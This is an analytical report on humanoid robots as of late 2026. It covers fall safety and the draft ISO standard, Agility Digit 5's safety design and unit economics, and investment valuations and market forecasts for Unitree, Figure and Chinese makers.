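Rodney Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. According to Scientific American, his reasons are the robots' poor coordination and the risk that they will fall. Three metres is about the length of a falling robot with its arms stretched out, plus one stumbling step. A robot trying to stop itself from falling can also be dangerous, because its powerful motors may swing a leg hard into someone beside it. Edwards (2025) reports in *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots* that Brooks means the advice to apply until someone builds a much safer two-legged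 robot. Brooks's company sells robots on wheels, but the physics behind his advice can be checked independently.

### Whether lighter robots avoid the other $80

Ani Kelkar of McKinsey said that only about $20 of every $100 companies spend on deploying robots buys the machine. TechSpot attributes the other $80 to protecting people from fast, heavy equipment, though it also mentions installation. That description fits conventional industrial robots, and TechSpot says separately that humanoids might avoid some of the expense. It cites no study or sample for the figure, so the figure is best treated as a consultant's rule of thumb.

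The argument for a saving is that humanoids weigh much less. TechSpot gives 57 kilograms for Tesla's Optimus and 35 for Unitree's G1. But Boston Dynamics lists Atlas at 90 kilograms, and Agility's Digit has doubled in weight since 2023, when The Robot Report put it at about 64 kilograms. 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026) reports that Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 metres tall. If its centre of mass is at half its height, a fall would release about 1,150 joules, even without a load. Agility has also raised the maximum load from about 16 kilograms to 23, and lifting more usually requires stronger motors and a sturdier frame.

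Low weight alone wouldn't make a humanoid safe, because a light one can still fall or hit someone with whatever it is carrying. Some collaborative arms, which are built to work beside people, weigh less than 35 kilograms, but they can't topple because they are bolted down.

Some of the $80 also pays for work that a humanoid would still require. If half goes on fences and safety sensors and half on installing and programming the robot, a humanoid that cost the same as the arm and needed no safety equipment would cut the bill from $100 to $60. But it would need its own sensors and safety computers, and today's Digit still needs the walls too. Humanoids could eventually avoid part of the $80, but only after their makers solve the safety problem, and making the robots light does little to solve it.

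### The missing standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes safety standards for several kinds of robot, but none yet for a balancing robot in a factory.

| Standard | What it covers | Why it doesn't settle the case |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | Doesn't address the risks of moving around |
| ISO/TS 15066 | Collaborative robots that share space with people | Written with arms in mind |
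| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Excludes robots that actively balance |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots, such as those in homes | Doesn't cover industrial sites |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that actively balance | Still a draft |

ISO's proposal for the new standard identifies most of these gaps. Another ISO draft, for industrial mobile robots in general, also excludes balancing robots and leaves them to ISO 25785-1.

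Extending the rules for collaborative arms to humanoids would be difficult. ISO/TS 15066 limits how hard a robot may press on each part of the body. For the chest, the limit is 140 newtons, or twice that in a brief impact. If a person's chest absorbed just a tenth of the 640 joules from a falling robot and compressed by five centimetres, the average force would be 64 ÷ 0.05, or 1,280 newtons, more than four times the limit for an impact. Software can make an arm move more gently but can't reduce the weight of a falling robot. A standard for humanoids therefore has to address how often they fall and who can be nearby when they do.

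In June 2026 ISO 25785-1 was a committee draft, out for comment. A draft normally goes through at least one more round of comments and voting before publication. The standard will cover robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", including four-legged robots and those that balance on wheels. It will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it won't cover robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. A second part, on installing the robots for particular jobs, will come later.

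The standard won't settle whether a humanoid is safe in a shop or a home, even once ISO publishes it. Home robots come under other standards, such as ISO 13482, which isn't specific to machines that fall over when they lose power.

### What the law requires

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the United States, employers must by law keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces this duty, along with rules on guarding machines. Warehouse operators therefore can't wait for a humanoid standard before dealing with the danger of a robot falling.

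Employers can also follow R15.08, a voluntary American series of standards on industrial mobile robots. Its third part, published in 2026, sets out the responsibilities of companies that use these robots. Agility is helping to write an accompanying technical report on robots that balance.

In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive in early 2027. Makers have to show that a machine meets the law's safety requirements before they sell it. The regulation also requires an outside body to assess certain safety systems that use self-evolving machine learning. How this applies to a humanoid's person detector could depend on whether the detector keeps changing after training. Agility plans to expand in Europe in early 2027, as these rules change. European standards bodies began a project to adopt ISO 25785-1 in January 2026, but Agility may expand there before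 they finish.

China is writing its own rules for humanoid robots. In August 2026 its industry ministry published a draft plan for at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). On 2 December the ministry announced a week of public comment on plans for mandatory standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety. Another, on ethics, would require a user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact and limit features that encourage emotional dependence, Xinhua reports. The ministry was still asking whether to start these projects, so none of them binds manufacturers yet.

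In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls. Fewer dealt with standards, cybersecurity or social effects.

### How Digit 5 should avoid people

Agility wants Digit 5 to work near people without barriers. Cameras and other sensors scan for anyone nearby, and lights and sounds warn that the robot is about to move. An independent safety controller makes the robot slow down, stop or sit if someone comes too close. When Digit encounters a safety situation it can't interpret, it puts down its load and squats, Black reports.

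Squatting is a sensible response because it lowers the robot's centre of mass. If Digit lowers its centre of mass from 0.9 metres to 0.4, the energy available for a fall drops by more than half. A robot sitting firmly on the floor may also stay upright without power, which would let its safety computer switch off the motors.

But squatting takes time. Designers of machine safety systems commonly assume that a person approaches at 1.6 metres a second. If Digit needed three seconds to notice someone, put down a tote and squat, that person could walk 4.8 metres in that time. With another two metres allowed in case Digit fell towards them, it would have to spot the person from almost seven metres away. It might manage that on an open floor, but not when someone steps out from behind a shelf. Digit could slow down at corners, but then it would move fewer totes.

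Agility has therefore added protection from outside the robot. With FORT Robotics, it is providing a pendant that lets a person stop Digit immediately and systems that extend Digit's awareness beyond its own sensors, according to *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026). An emergency stop is useful when someone notices a problem early, but few people could find and press the button in the 1.3 seconds a fall takes.

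Nvidia's Halos, a set of safety hardware and software, can also use cameras mounted around a building, which could see a person hidden from Digit by a shelf. Software tracks people and machines across the cameras and sends decisions to a separate safety processor, which can slow or stop a robot. If steam covers a lens or a light fails, the system stops using the affected images and relies on the robot's own protection.

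Halos can also use the cameras to relax a machine's safety limits. In NVIDIA's example, an autonomous forklift keeps stopping in a lorry trailer because its sensors mistake the walls for obstacles. When the cameras detect nobody in the loading area, Halos temporarily switches off the forklift's own safety system so it can work faster. This is reasonable if the cameras are reliable, but if they miss someone, the forklift no longer has its own sensors as a backup.

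### What has a certificate

Peggy Johnson, Agility's chief executive, said in an interview for McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that cooperative safety was a hard problem, "but we have solved it". The certificates issued so far support a narrower claim.

Halos Core, the operating system at the base of Nvidia's platform, is certified to automotive safety standards. The testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept for the forklift example. Neither assessment covers a complete humanoid working near people.

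For Digit, Agility is using an Nvidia laboratory accredited to inspect safety software, AI components and cybersecurity. The laboratory can issue an inspection certificate, which Agility would take to an independent agency for final certification. Nvidia described this as work in progress when it launched Halos for robots in June 2026. Claims Journal and 凤凰网 mentioned no final certificate when reporting Digit 5's launch three months later. Agility planned to start general sales at the end of 2027, some months after the first deliveries to selected customers.

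A certificate for the safety computer would also not show how reliably the robot detects people. Nvidia describes the safety processor in its robot computer as capable of meeting SIL 3, a demanding reliability level. For a safety function in continuous use, SIL 3 allows fewer than one dangerous hardware failure per ten million hours on average. That limit does not cover how often an AI detector fails to recognise a person kneeling behind a pallet, an error that could let the robot keep walking even if the computer is working perfectly.

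Agility recognises this problem. It wants makers to measure how often safety AI fails, identify the causes and keep monitoring it after deployment. It is helping to write a separate technical specification on AI in safety systems. A customer should ask for the detector's miss rate in a working warehouse, including for people who are crouching, partly hidden or carrying large boxes.

### Accusations and evidence of harm

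Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, filed the best-known lawsuit over humanoid safety in a California federal court in November 2025. According to CNBC, he alleged that Figure had fired him after he warned executives that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure said it had dismissed him for poor performance and called his allegations false.

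Neither Gruendel's complaint nor Figure's denial is a finding of fact. The alleged damage to the refrigerator would show that the robot could hit hard, but not that it had injured anyone. A court could also decide whether Figure fired Gruendel unlawfully without deciding whether its current robots are safe.

Agility cites demonstrations in which robots have bumped into or struck people, and concludes that their makers have not prioritised safety. Agility competes with those makers, and some of the robots may have been under remote control. But such collisions matter even when no one is hurt. Factories record near misses because the same fault may injure someone next time.

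Agility's 65,000 operating hours can't show how safe Digit 5 will be among people, because earlier Digits worked behind barriers. By the same calculation as for breakdowns, the fleet would need to work about three million hours near people without a serious injury to give a customer 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one per million hours. A fleet of 500 robots, each working 20 hours a day for 300 days a year, would take a year to reach that total.

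## What an hour of robot work costs

Agility Robotics had net sales of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of about $140 million, Crowe reports. The figures come from the Form S-4, a merger document filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 4 September 2026. Much of the loss came from research and preparing to manufacture, so it doesn't show whether a single robot can cover its own costs. But the direct cost of the goods and services Agility sold was about 2.5 times its sales, according to Sankar, an investor who analysed the filing. Nearly two-thirds of the sales were to parties with a stake in the company or other close ties to it. One investor bought five robots, agreeing to pay $210,000 for each.

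Agility had $103 million in cash at the end of 2025, after using almost $100 million that year. Its managers warned that the money would not last another twelve months. The merger and related financing have since raised about $465 million before expenses, according to *First humanoid robot on the street* (Turoczy, 2026).

### Renting or buying a Digit

Agility plans to offer Digit 5 in two ways. A customer can subscribe, paying a one-off deployment fee of $25,000 and then $8,500 a month, which covers software and maintenance. Or it can buy the robot for about $200,000 and pay $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Over the five years that Agility expects a robot to last, subscribing costs $535,000 and buying costs about $400,000.

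Buying becomes cheaper than subscribing after almost exactly three years. A customer that isn't sure the robot will work should probably subscribe anyway, since that leaves most of the risk with Agility. These prices are examples, and each customer will negotiate its own contract.

Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst has said the subscription should cost "an amount comparable to the cost of human labor", according to Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026). The company is therefore basing its price on what customers pay their workers as well as on what the robot costs to build.

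Spread over five years, the deployment fee adds $5,000 a year to the $102,000 annual subscription, for a total of $107,000. If the robot works 5,000 hours a year, or about 96 a week, it costs $21 an hour. If it works 2,000 hours, roughly one full-time job, it costs $54 an hour, because the customer pays the same subscription even when the robot is idle.

Other estimates are much lower. The consultancy Roland Berger projects an operating cost of $2 an hour, and the bank JPMorgan estimates $10 to $12, according to *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* (Rojas, 2026). Roland Berger's figure is for robots in use at large scale and excludes the cost of buying or leasing them. Even as an operating cost, it looks low for Digit, because Agility expects to spend about $15,000 a year servicing each robot, which is $3 an hour at 5,000 hours a year.

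### How fast the robot has to work

An hour of Digit's time is worth the same as an hour of a person's only if both get the same amount done. Let A be the robot's annual cost, H the hours it works in a year and p its pace, measured as a fraction of a person's output per hour. The cost of getting one person-hour of work done is then:

A ÷ (H × p)

The robot breaks even when this equals the hourly cost of a worker, w. Rearranging gives the pace it needs:

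p = A ÷ (H × w)

To break even against a worker who costs $30 an hour including benefits, a Digit that works 5,000 hours a year must reach 107,000 ÷ (5,000 × 30), or 71 per cent of human pace. If it works only a single day shift, or 2,000 hours a year, it would have to be 78 per cent faster than a person.

Time the robot loses to faults counts against its pace. Rojas reports that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker. At half of human pace and 5,000 hours a year, the work would cost $43 per person-hour. Reaching $30 would take about 7,100 hours a year, or 19.5 hours every day. That is close to the 20-hour daily limit that Agility gives for the current Digit, according to GeekWire. At 60 per cent of human pace, which UBTech's chairman has claimed for its robots, the cost would be $36 at 5,000 hours a year.

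Someone also has to free a stuck robot or pick up what it drops. If an attendant who costs $30 an hour looks after four robots, each robot's hourly cost rises by $7.50. The table shows what a customer would pay for one person-hour of work.

| Pace and attendance | 5,000 hours a year | 2,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Human pace, no attendant | $21 | $54 |
| Human pace, one attendant for four robots | $29 | $61 |
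| Half pace, no attendant | $43 | $107 |
| Half pace, one attendant for four robots | $58 | $122 |

If the attendant earns the same as the worker, sharing one attendant among n robots raises the break-even pace by 1/n of human pace. A Digit working 5,000 hours a year breaks even at 71 per cent of human pace without an attendant. It needs to reach 81 per cent if ten robots share an attendant, 96 per cent if four do, and about 120 per cent if two do. These figures exclude the cost of any barriers or scanners the site still needs.

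The pace a robot needs to match the cost of human labour also depends on the wage. Sankar starts from the median pay of American warehouse labourers, about $18.40 an hour, and estimates that they cost an employer $24 to $28 an hour once taxes and benefits or an agency's markup are included. At $26 an hour, the robot in the simplest case has to reach 82 per cent of human pace. In a country where the same worker costs $10 an hour, it would have to work more than twice as fast as a person.

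### How much pace can change

Robotera, a Beijing robot maker, began installing its machines at a China Post logistics centre in Shenzhen in November 2025. According to Huxiu's *一台人形机器人，到底要工作多久才能回本？* (2026), the robots had handled about 600 parcels an hour in the company's own tests but managed only about 100 in Shenzhen before their pace improved. The building was dim at night, some surfaces reflected light, and the parcels included soft bags and odd shapes. The robots also lost their connections and stopped.

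Engineers collected data and retrained the models by day and watched the robots work at night. The rate reached about 900 parcels an hour in March 2026 and 1,200 by the end of May. People at the same centre average a little over 1,000, and the most skilled reach about 1,200.

If such a robot cost as much as a Digit and worked 5,000 hours a year, the sorting a person does in an hour would have cost about $214 at the start and $18 by May. If two engineers, each costing $100,000 a year, spent six months on the site's six robots, their time would add about $17,000 per robot, or $3,300 a year over five years. That is affordable if the robots then stay at the job for years, but much less so if the company has to repeat the engineering whenever the parcels or the lighting change.

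At some sites, long hours are harder to arrange than a faster pace because they depend on the customer's business. BMW scheduled Figure's robots for ten hours a day, Monday to Friday, or about 2,600 hours a year. At Digit's price, that schedule would cost $41 an hour even if the robots worked without stopping during those hours. A warehouse may run two shifts before Christmas and one in February. The customer saves money only on hours it would otherwise have paid someone to work, so giving a robot unnecessary jobs doesn't help.

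### Agility's promise of a quick payback

Agility estimates that a customer who buys a Digit will recover the purchase price in about 1.1 years. Its chief executive, Peggy Johnson, earlier gave a target of under two years, based on comparing the robot with a worker who costs $30 an hour, according to The Robot Report.

According to Huxiu, Agility gets its new figure by assuming that Digit works 120 hours a week and that each hour replaces an hour of human work costing $30.50. The robot would then do about $190,000 worth of work in its first year, and dividing $200,000 by $190,000 gives roughly 1.1 years. The calculation leaves out the $20,000 deployment fee and the $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. With both included, the customer has to recover $220,000 from a net saving of about $154,000 a year, which takes 1.4 years.

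That would still be an excellent investment, but it depends on the assumed hours and pace. At half the human pace, payback would take three to four years. At full pace on a single 40-hour shift, the customer would not recover its money within the robot's five-year life.

In Agility's model, one robot works about 31,000 hours over those five years and saves the customer roughly $670,000. This saving also depends on labour costs rising by 5 per cent a year, and would be about $550,000 if they stayed flat. The assumption about hours is more doubtful, because all the Digits ever used at customers' sites have worked a combined 65,000 hours, about as many as two robots would in the model.

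### What a Digit costs its maker

According to Black, the materials for the fourth-generation Digit cost $125,000. Sankar says the materials for Digit 5 will cost about $150,000 when it goes on sale, and that Agility aims to cut that to $75,000 once it builds 1,000 robots a year and to $30,000 at 10,000 a year. Delivering and installing a robot should cost another $15,000.

At launch, each robot costs Agility about $240,000 including five years of servicing, or $9.60 an hour at 5,000 hours a year. The subscriber pays $21 an hour. If the cost of materials fell to $30,000, Agility's cost would fall to $4.80 an hour. Customers might not see much of that saving, because Agility wants to price its robots close to the cost of labour. They would be more likely to benefit if a competitor offered an equally capable robot for less.

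These estimates leave out research, management and sales. Each subscription robot would contribute about $59,000 a year towards those costs, so Agility would need roughly 2,400 of them to cover a loss the size of 2025's. It plans to have about 800 Digit 5s in use in 2027 and 7,000 in 2030.

### The $300 million order

Agility says it has more than $300 million in "committed" orders for Digit 5. GeekWire reports that they all come from one three-year subscription contract for 1,000 robots with a customer Agility has not named. The contract depends on Agility meeting milestones and delivering the promised features, so the customer may take fewer robots or none.

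As the robots go into service, the customer also receives warrants, which are rights to buy Agility shares. Agility deducts the warrants' value from sales under its accounting rules. The order is therefore weaker evidence that a customer would pay full price for the robots' work alone.

Agility pays for a robot's materials once but collects the $100,000 fee every year. Three years of fees come to about $300,000 per robot, or 2.4 times the $125,000 cost of the materials in the older Digit. Black notes that the yearly fee is "below" that cost and calls this a mismatch that Agility has to resolve, but the comparison counts only one year of fees. The contract is for Digit 5, which costs more to build, but three years of fees still leave about $90,000 after $150,000 for materials, $15,000 for installation and $45,000 for servicing over the three years.

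Agility has to pay to build its robots before they bring in much revenue. At launch costs, it takes about 21 months of subscription payments, minus servicing costs, to cover a robot's materials. Agility would spend about $150 million building 1,000 robots before they earned much, and it had not arranged any loans or equipment leasing to pay for them when it filed the S-4.

If the customer renews after three years, Agility collects two more years of fees from a robot it has already paid for. A customer that ran only one shift might find the robot too expensive and not renew, and Agility would then have to find somewhere else to put it. Agility wrote off $2.8 million in assets in 2025. Sankar suspects these were older Digits that didn't last the expected five years, though the filing doesn't identify them.

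### Why a $20,000 robot may not be cheaper

Agility's chairman, Damion Shelton, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that a Chinese humanoid was on sale in the United States for less than $20,000, a tenth of Digit's price. He called the Chinese technology "well designed, highly capable" and asked Congress to take Chinese competition seriously, but he also warned that security researchers had found a flaw that would let an outsider take control of that robot. According to Black, the Federal Communications Commission has since added Chinese robots to its list of banned imports, so an American warehouse may not be able to buy one.

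If a customer could buy the $20,000 robot and paid as much as a Digit owner for deployment, software and maintenance, the total cost over five years would be $220,000, compared with $400,000 for Digit. That is a saving of 45 per cent, even though the purchase price is 90 per cent lower.

At 5,000 hours a year, the cheap robot would cost $8.80 an hour and a purchased Digit $16. If the cheap robot worked at a quarter of human pace, with one attendant for every two robots, the work a person does in an hour would cost $95. A Digit working at 80 per cent of human pace, with one attendant for every ten robots, would do the same work for $24. These paces are invented. If the cheap robot performed as well as the Digit in this example, it would do the work for $15, and Agility would be in serious trouble. But no price is low enough to justify buying a robot that overheats after carrying a few boxes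 or can't lift the customer's totes.

### Which improvement would save the most

If a customer bought a Digit for $200,000 and used it for 2,500 hours a year, at a total cost of $80,000 a year, the robot would cost $32 an hour. An attendant who costs $30 an hour and looks after three robots would add $10, for a total of $42. At half of human pace, the robot would need two hours to do the work a person does in one, so that work would cost $84. The table shows how this figure changes when one input at a time improves by a factor of two.

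| Improvement | Cost per person-hour of work |
|---|---|
| One attendant for six robots instead of three | $74 |
| Purchase price of $100,000 instead of $200,000 | $68 |
| 5,000 hours a year instead of 2,500 | $52 |
| Full human pace instead of half | $42 |

A faster working pace saves the customer the most because it gets more work out of every dollar spent, including the attendant's wages. Running the robot longer saves less because it spreads the cost of the robot and its maintenance over more hours, but not the cost of the attendant. A lower purchase price saves the least because the customer still has to pay for maintenance and the attendant.

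None of these improvements alone makes the robot as cheap as a worker who costs $30 an hour. The only pair that does is a faster pace and longer hours, which together bring the robot's cost to $26 an hour. A more reliable robot would help with both, since it would spend less of each shift waiting for help and could work at night with fewer staff.

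## Investment, market forecasts and missed dates

Digit would probably have to work faster and for longer hours than it does now to undercut a human worker, but people who buy Agility's shares are already paying for a robot that can. Hype in this sense can be measured as the gap between what the robots have already done and what a share price or market forecast requires. A share price makes sense only if the company eventually earns a certain profit, and a forecast comes true only if customers put a certain number of robots to work. A wide gap doesn't prove investors wrong, because the robots may improve enough to close it, but it shows how much investors are relying on progress that hasn't happened yet.

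### How much money has gone in

McKinsey estimates that investors put about $5 billion into humanoid start-ups in 2025. Dealroom, a start-up database, counts nearly $12 billion of venture capital in 2026 by late November, more than double the record set in 2025, Lichtenberg reports. That puts Dealroom's 2025 figure below $6 billion, which is consistent with McKinsey's estimate. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* cites a report by an IEEE robotics society that puts the 2025 total much lower, at roughly $3 billion, up from $1.4 billion in 2024. The totals may differ because the sources count different companies as humanoid makers and include different kinds of investment.

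Investment totals depend heavily on what each database counts. The deal database IT Juzi counted 93.5 billion yuan (about $14 billion) of Chinese investment in "embodied intelligence" in the first half of 2026, 钛媒体 reports. That is more than Dealroom's worldwide total for almost eleven months. But the Chinese figure covers robots of every shape and may also include money that Dealroom doesn't count as venture capital.

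Chinese investment in the sector slowed sharply in the autumn. IT Juzi counted 91 deals worth 31.3 billion yuan in August, but only 19 worth 4.9 billion in the first half of October. Even doubled, October's total would be less than a third of August's. China's national holiday takes up the first week of October, which explains some of the drop. But one investor told TMTPost that their firm had not put a single company in the sector before its investment committee since Unitree went public in August.

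### What the valuations require

Investors valued Figure at $2.6 billion in early 2024 and at $39 billion in September 2025, a fifteenfold rise in 19 months. Figure doesn't publish its accounts, so outsiders can't compare that valuation with its sales. Its best-documented work during that time was at BMW, where two robots loaded sheet metal.

Agility went public by merging with a special-purpose acquisition company (SPAC), which Deutscher (2026), in *Humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics debuts on the Nasdaq after SPAC merger*, describes as a shell company that sells shares to the public and then merges with a private business. The deal valued Agility at $2.5 billion, which Crowe calculates is roughly 1,400 times its 2025 sales.

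Agility plans to have about 800 Digit 5 robots in use in 2027, 7,000 by 2030 and up to 25,000 by 2035. The fleet would have to double every year until 2030, then grow by about 29 per cent a year. At the planned subscription price, 800 robots would bring in about $82 million a year, 7,000 about $714 million and 25,000 about $2.55 billion. Because Agility expects each robot to last five years, it would have to build about 5,000 a year to keep 25,000 in use.

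For an investor who buys at the $2.5 billion valuation and wants 20 per cent a year from such a risky company if its plan succeeds, Agility would have to be worth about $13 billion by the end of 2035. That is five times its planned sales for that year, which is plausible for a profitable company that is still growing. If Agility reached only half its sales target, it would have to be valued at ten times sales. These sums assume that Agility issues no more shares, although it will probably need more money to build the robots. The price therefore makes sense if the plan largely works, but Agility has yet to supply any of the 800 robots.

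Many of the SPAC's shareholders took their money back before the merger, leaving only about $164 million of an expected $420 million, according to Rojas. Many people buy SPAC shares as a safe place to hold cash and always plan to withdraw it, so these withdrawals are weaker evidence against Agility than they appear. The later fall in the share price is stronger evidence. The shares opened at $11.26 on 5 November, above the deal price of $10, but were trading at $6.94 on 18 November, according to FinancialContent's *Agility Robotics, Inc*. At that price, the company, which the deal had valued at $2.5 billion, was worth about $1.7 billion, still nearly 1,000 times its 2025 sales.

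Companies that do business with a robot maker have also invested in it. In July 2026 the British start-up Humanoid raised $152 million at a valuation of $1.35 billion from investors including Schaeffler, according to Reuters' *Robotics startup Humanoid raises $152 million Series A round*. Schaeffler has also agreed to use Humanoid's robots and to sell it actuators. Schaeffler may simply know the product well and like it, but an order from a company that profits when the robot maker grows is weaker evidence of demand than an order from an independent customer.

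### Unitree's first months on the stock market

Unitree already makes a profit, which is unusual for a humanoid maker. In 2025 it earned about 278 million yuan on sales of 1.7 billion, or about 590 million without one-off items, according to Gasgoo's *Robot "IPO Wave" Hits the Brakes* (2026). Caixin's *Chinese Robot-Maker Unitree Soars 629% in Shanghai Debut* (2026) reports that the company planned to raise 4.2 billion yuan on Shanghai's STAR Market, which specialises in technology companies, and raised 6.1 billion. New investors paid 150.8 yuan a share, 219 times the company's annual profit per share, according to Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree surges nearly 630% on Shanghai market debut* (2026).

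Unitree's shares began trading on 19 August at 1,100 yuan and closed at 845, up 460 per cent on the issue price. The closing price valued the company at about 342 billion yuan (roughly $51 billion), well above Figure's valuation. By 24 August the price was down to 603 yuan, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Robot Maker Unitree Loses Nearly USD15 Billion in Market Cap* (2026), and on 10 September it briefly fell below 500.

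Unitree's share price then recovered, touching 809 yuan on 10 November, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Stock Extends Rebound, Briefly Touching 809 Yuan* (2026). On 23 November the shares rose 20 per cent to close at 708 yuan, according to Zhang's *Unitree Robotics shares surge 20% as humanoid robot companies rally* (2026). By then, investors who bought at the issue price had more than quadrupled their money, while those who bought at the opening price had lost 36 per cent.

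The first-day jump is poor evidence of excitement about humanoids in particular. *Unitree, famous for its dancing robots, surges by 460%* (Gordon, 2026) explains that large rises are common because Chinese regulators try to keep issue prices low to protect small investors. The memory-chip maker CXMT also rose 460 per cent on its first day, three weeks before Unitree. Unitree sold only a tenth of its shares in the offering, and existing shareholders usually have to wait before they can sell theirs. With so few shares available, a few eager buyers can push the price up sharply.

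The price that remained in November is better evidence. At 708 yuan, the shares cost about 1,030 times Unitree's 2025 profit, or 485 times its profit without one-off items. Even 30 times profit would be a high price for an established company, and Unitree would have to earn about 9.5 billion yuan a year to bring 708 yuan down to that multiple. If its profit grew by 50 per cent every year, that would take seven to nine years, depending on which 2025 profit figure is used.

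Unitree is growing quickly, but the growth is slowing. Sales more than quadrupled in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 they rose 69 per cent while profit fell 53 per cent, partly because Unitree spent more on research and on publicity around the Spring Festival Gala, according to Yicai's *Chinese Robot Makers Soar as Unitree Closes In on USD619 Million IPO* (2026). Sales rose 48.5 per cent in the first half, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics opens 629.44% higher per share on Shanghai Stock Exchange* (2026). Second-quarter growth must therefore have been about 39 per cent.

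Unitree also gets much of its business from a market that may be too small for such profits. Gasgoo reports that research and education accounted for 73.6 per cent of its humanoid sales in the first nine months of 2025, and industry for about 9 per cent. The United States provided 18 per cent of the company's total sales in 2025. In July 2026 it banned new foreign-made robots, though not models already on sale there. To justify its price, Unitree will probably have to sell robots to many more customers who want them to do a job.

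### Why Beijing warned of a bubble

On 27 November 2025 China's main economic-planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned that a bubble could form in humanoid robots. Its spokeswoman, Li Chao, spoke of "balancing the speed of growth against the risk of bubbles", according to Capital Brief's *China warns of bubble risk in humanoid robot sector*. Bloomberg's *China Warns of Bubble Risks in Booming Humanoid Robots Arena* (2025) reports that more than 150 Chinese companies were making humanoids, and that Li worried a flood of very similar robots would squeeze out real research. Goldman Sachs had recently warned that factories were expanding without actual orders, according to AFP's *China says humanoid robot buzz carries bubble risk* (2025).

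Official support continued after the warning. In June 2026 the head of China's securities regulator promised to make it easier for AI companies to list on the STAR Market, according to Global Times' *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field* (2026). Unitree listed two months later. By 9 September regulators were making it harder for humanoid start-ups to get IPO approval, according to The Information's *China Curbs Humanoid IPOs After Unitree’s Volatile Debut*.

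One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that stock listings by humanoid robot companies had effectively stopped for now, and another said there was no formal ban, according to The Straits Times' *China slows humanoid robot IPO rush as hype outruns reality* (2026). Regulators had used "window guidance", meaning informal instructions to banks and investment firms. They did not answer Reuters' questions, and because they had published no rule, the policy could change without any announcement.

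The regulators' main concern was who buys the robots. Some makers earn a lot from data-collection centres and joint ventures in which local governments may provide 80 to 90 per cent of the initial investment. These sales help a maker raise money at a higher valuation and qualify for a stock market listing. A person close to humanoid investors told Reuters that some companies' valuations could fall by 60 to 70 per cent without the income from data-collection centres. This is one anonymous estimate, but it fits the shipment figures on who buys humanoids.

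Private investment showed signs of a bubble. Leo Wang, a venture capitalist at Qianchuang Capital, told Reuters that some founders attracted dozens of interested investors within weeks and refused the usual checks on their businesses. By September, some private valuations had fallen by 30 to 50 per cent. That month Zhu Xiaohu, another venture capitalist, suggested to a Beijing audience that all of China's 200 or so humanoid makers could make a robot that danced or boxed. He expected most of them to be gone within ten years.

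Chinese policy also pushes share prices up. On the day Unitree's shares rose 20 per cent, four government departments published a plan that encourages the use of service robots in elderly care, Zhang reports. A day earlier, regulators had announced measures to stop a general fall in share prices. Neither announcement made Unitree's robots more capable, so a rise or fall in its shares over a few weeks is weak evidence about the technology.

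### How a market forecast is made

A typical forecast starts with the number of jobs a robot might do. The forecaster estimates what share of them suits a humanoid, how many of those customers will have adopted one by a given year, and how many robots each job needs:

robots in use = jobs × suitable share × adopted share × robots per job

Forecasters calculate the market's size in money by multiplying the number of robots sold each year by the price. Slow robots can therefore make a forecast larger. If a robot works at half human speed, each job needs two, so the forecast doubles unless the forecaster also assumes that fewer customers will want them.

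Forecasters often draw adoption as an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off:

adopted share = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here t is the year, m is the year when half the possible customers have adopted the robot, and k sets how quickly adoption spreads. Suppose 500 million jobs look suitable for robots, robots can actually do 40 per cent of them, each job needs one robot, and k is 0.4. The table shows the effect of moving m from 2045 to 2050.

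| Halfway year | Robots in 2035 | Robots in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 2045 | 3.6 million | 176 million |
| 2050 | 0.5 million | 100 million |

Moving the halfway year back by five years cuts the 2035 forecast by a factor of seven, but the 2050 forecast by less than half. Nobody can tell from today's shipments which halfway year is right, so a forecaster can choose from a very wide range of numbers for 2035 without making an obvious mistake.

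The engineering company FEV expects one million working humanoids by 2035, while the bank Morgan Stanley expects nearly one billion by 2050. Both could be right, but only if the number of robots grew by about 58 per cent a year for the 15 years in between, doubling roughly every 18 months. New technologies can grow that fast from a small base, but few keep it up until there is more than one machine for every four people now in work. If each robot lasted ten years, factories would have to build 100 million a year just to replace old ones, ten times the output Tesla hopes eventually to reach in Texas.

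Market forecasts depend on the price of robots as much as on the number sold. 钛媒体 quotes a popular estimate that multiplies the number of phones by the price of a car, but people buy so many phones partly because they cost much less than cars. Unitree's average price fell sharply as its shipments grew, so its revenue rose much more slowly than the number of robots it shipped. A forecast that combines mass sales with today's prices is probably several times too high.

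Even short-range forecasts have been far off, and some have been too low. In January 2026 Morgan Stanley forecast Chinese humanoid shipments of 14,000 for the year, and by June it had raised that to 50,000, according to 钛媒体. Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 shipments worldwide in the first half, 86 per cent of them from five Chinese makers, so Chinese shipments passed the January forecast within six months. HSBC's analysts warned in July that the surge "could be illusionary" and was unlikely to last another year or two unless the robots' AI improved significantly, Gordon reports. Shipments kept rising in the third quarter, but it is too early to judge HSBC's forecast.

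### Predictions and what happened

Dated predictions are easier to check than valuations. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

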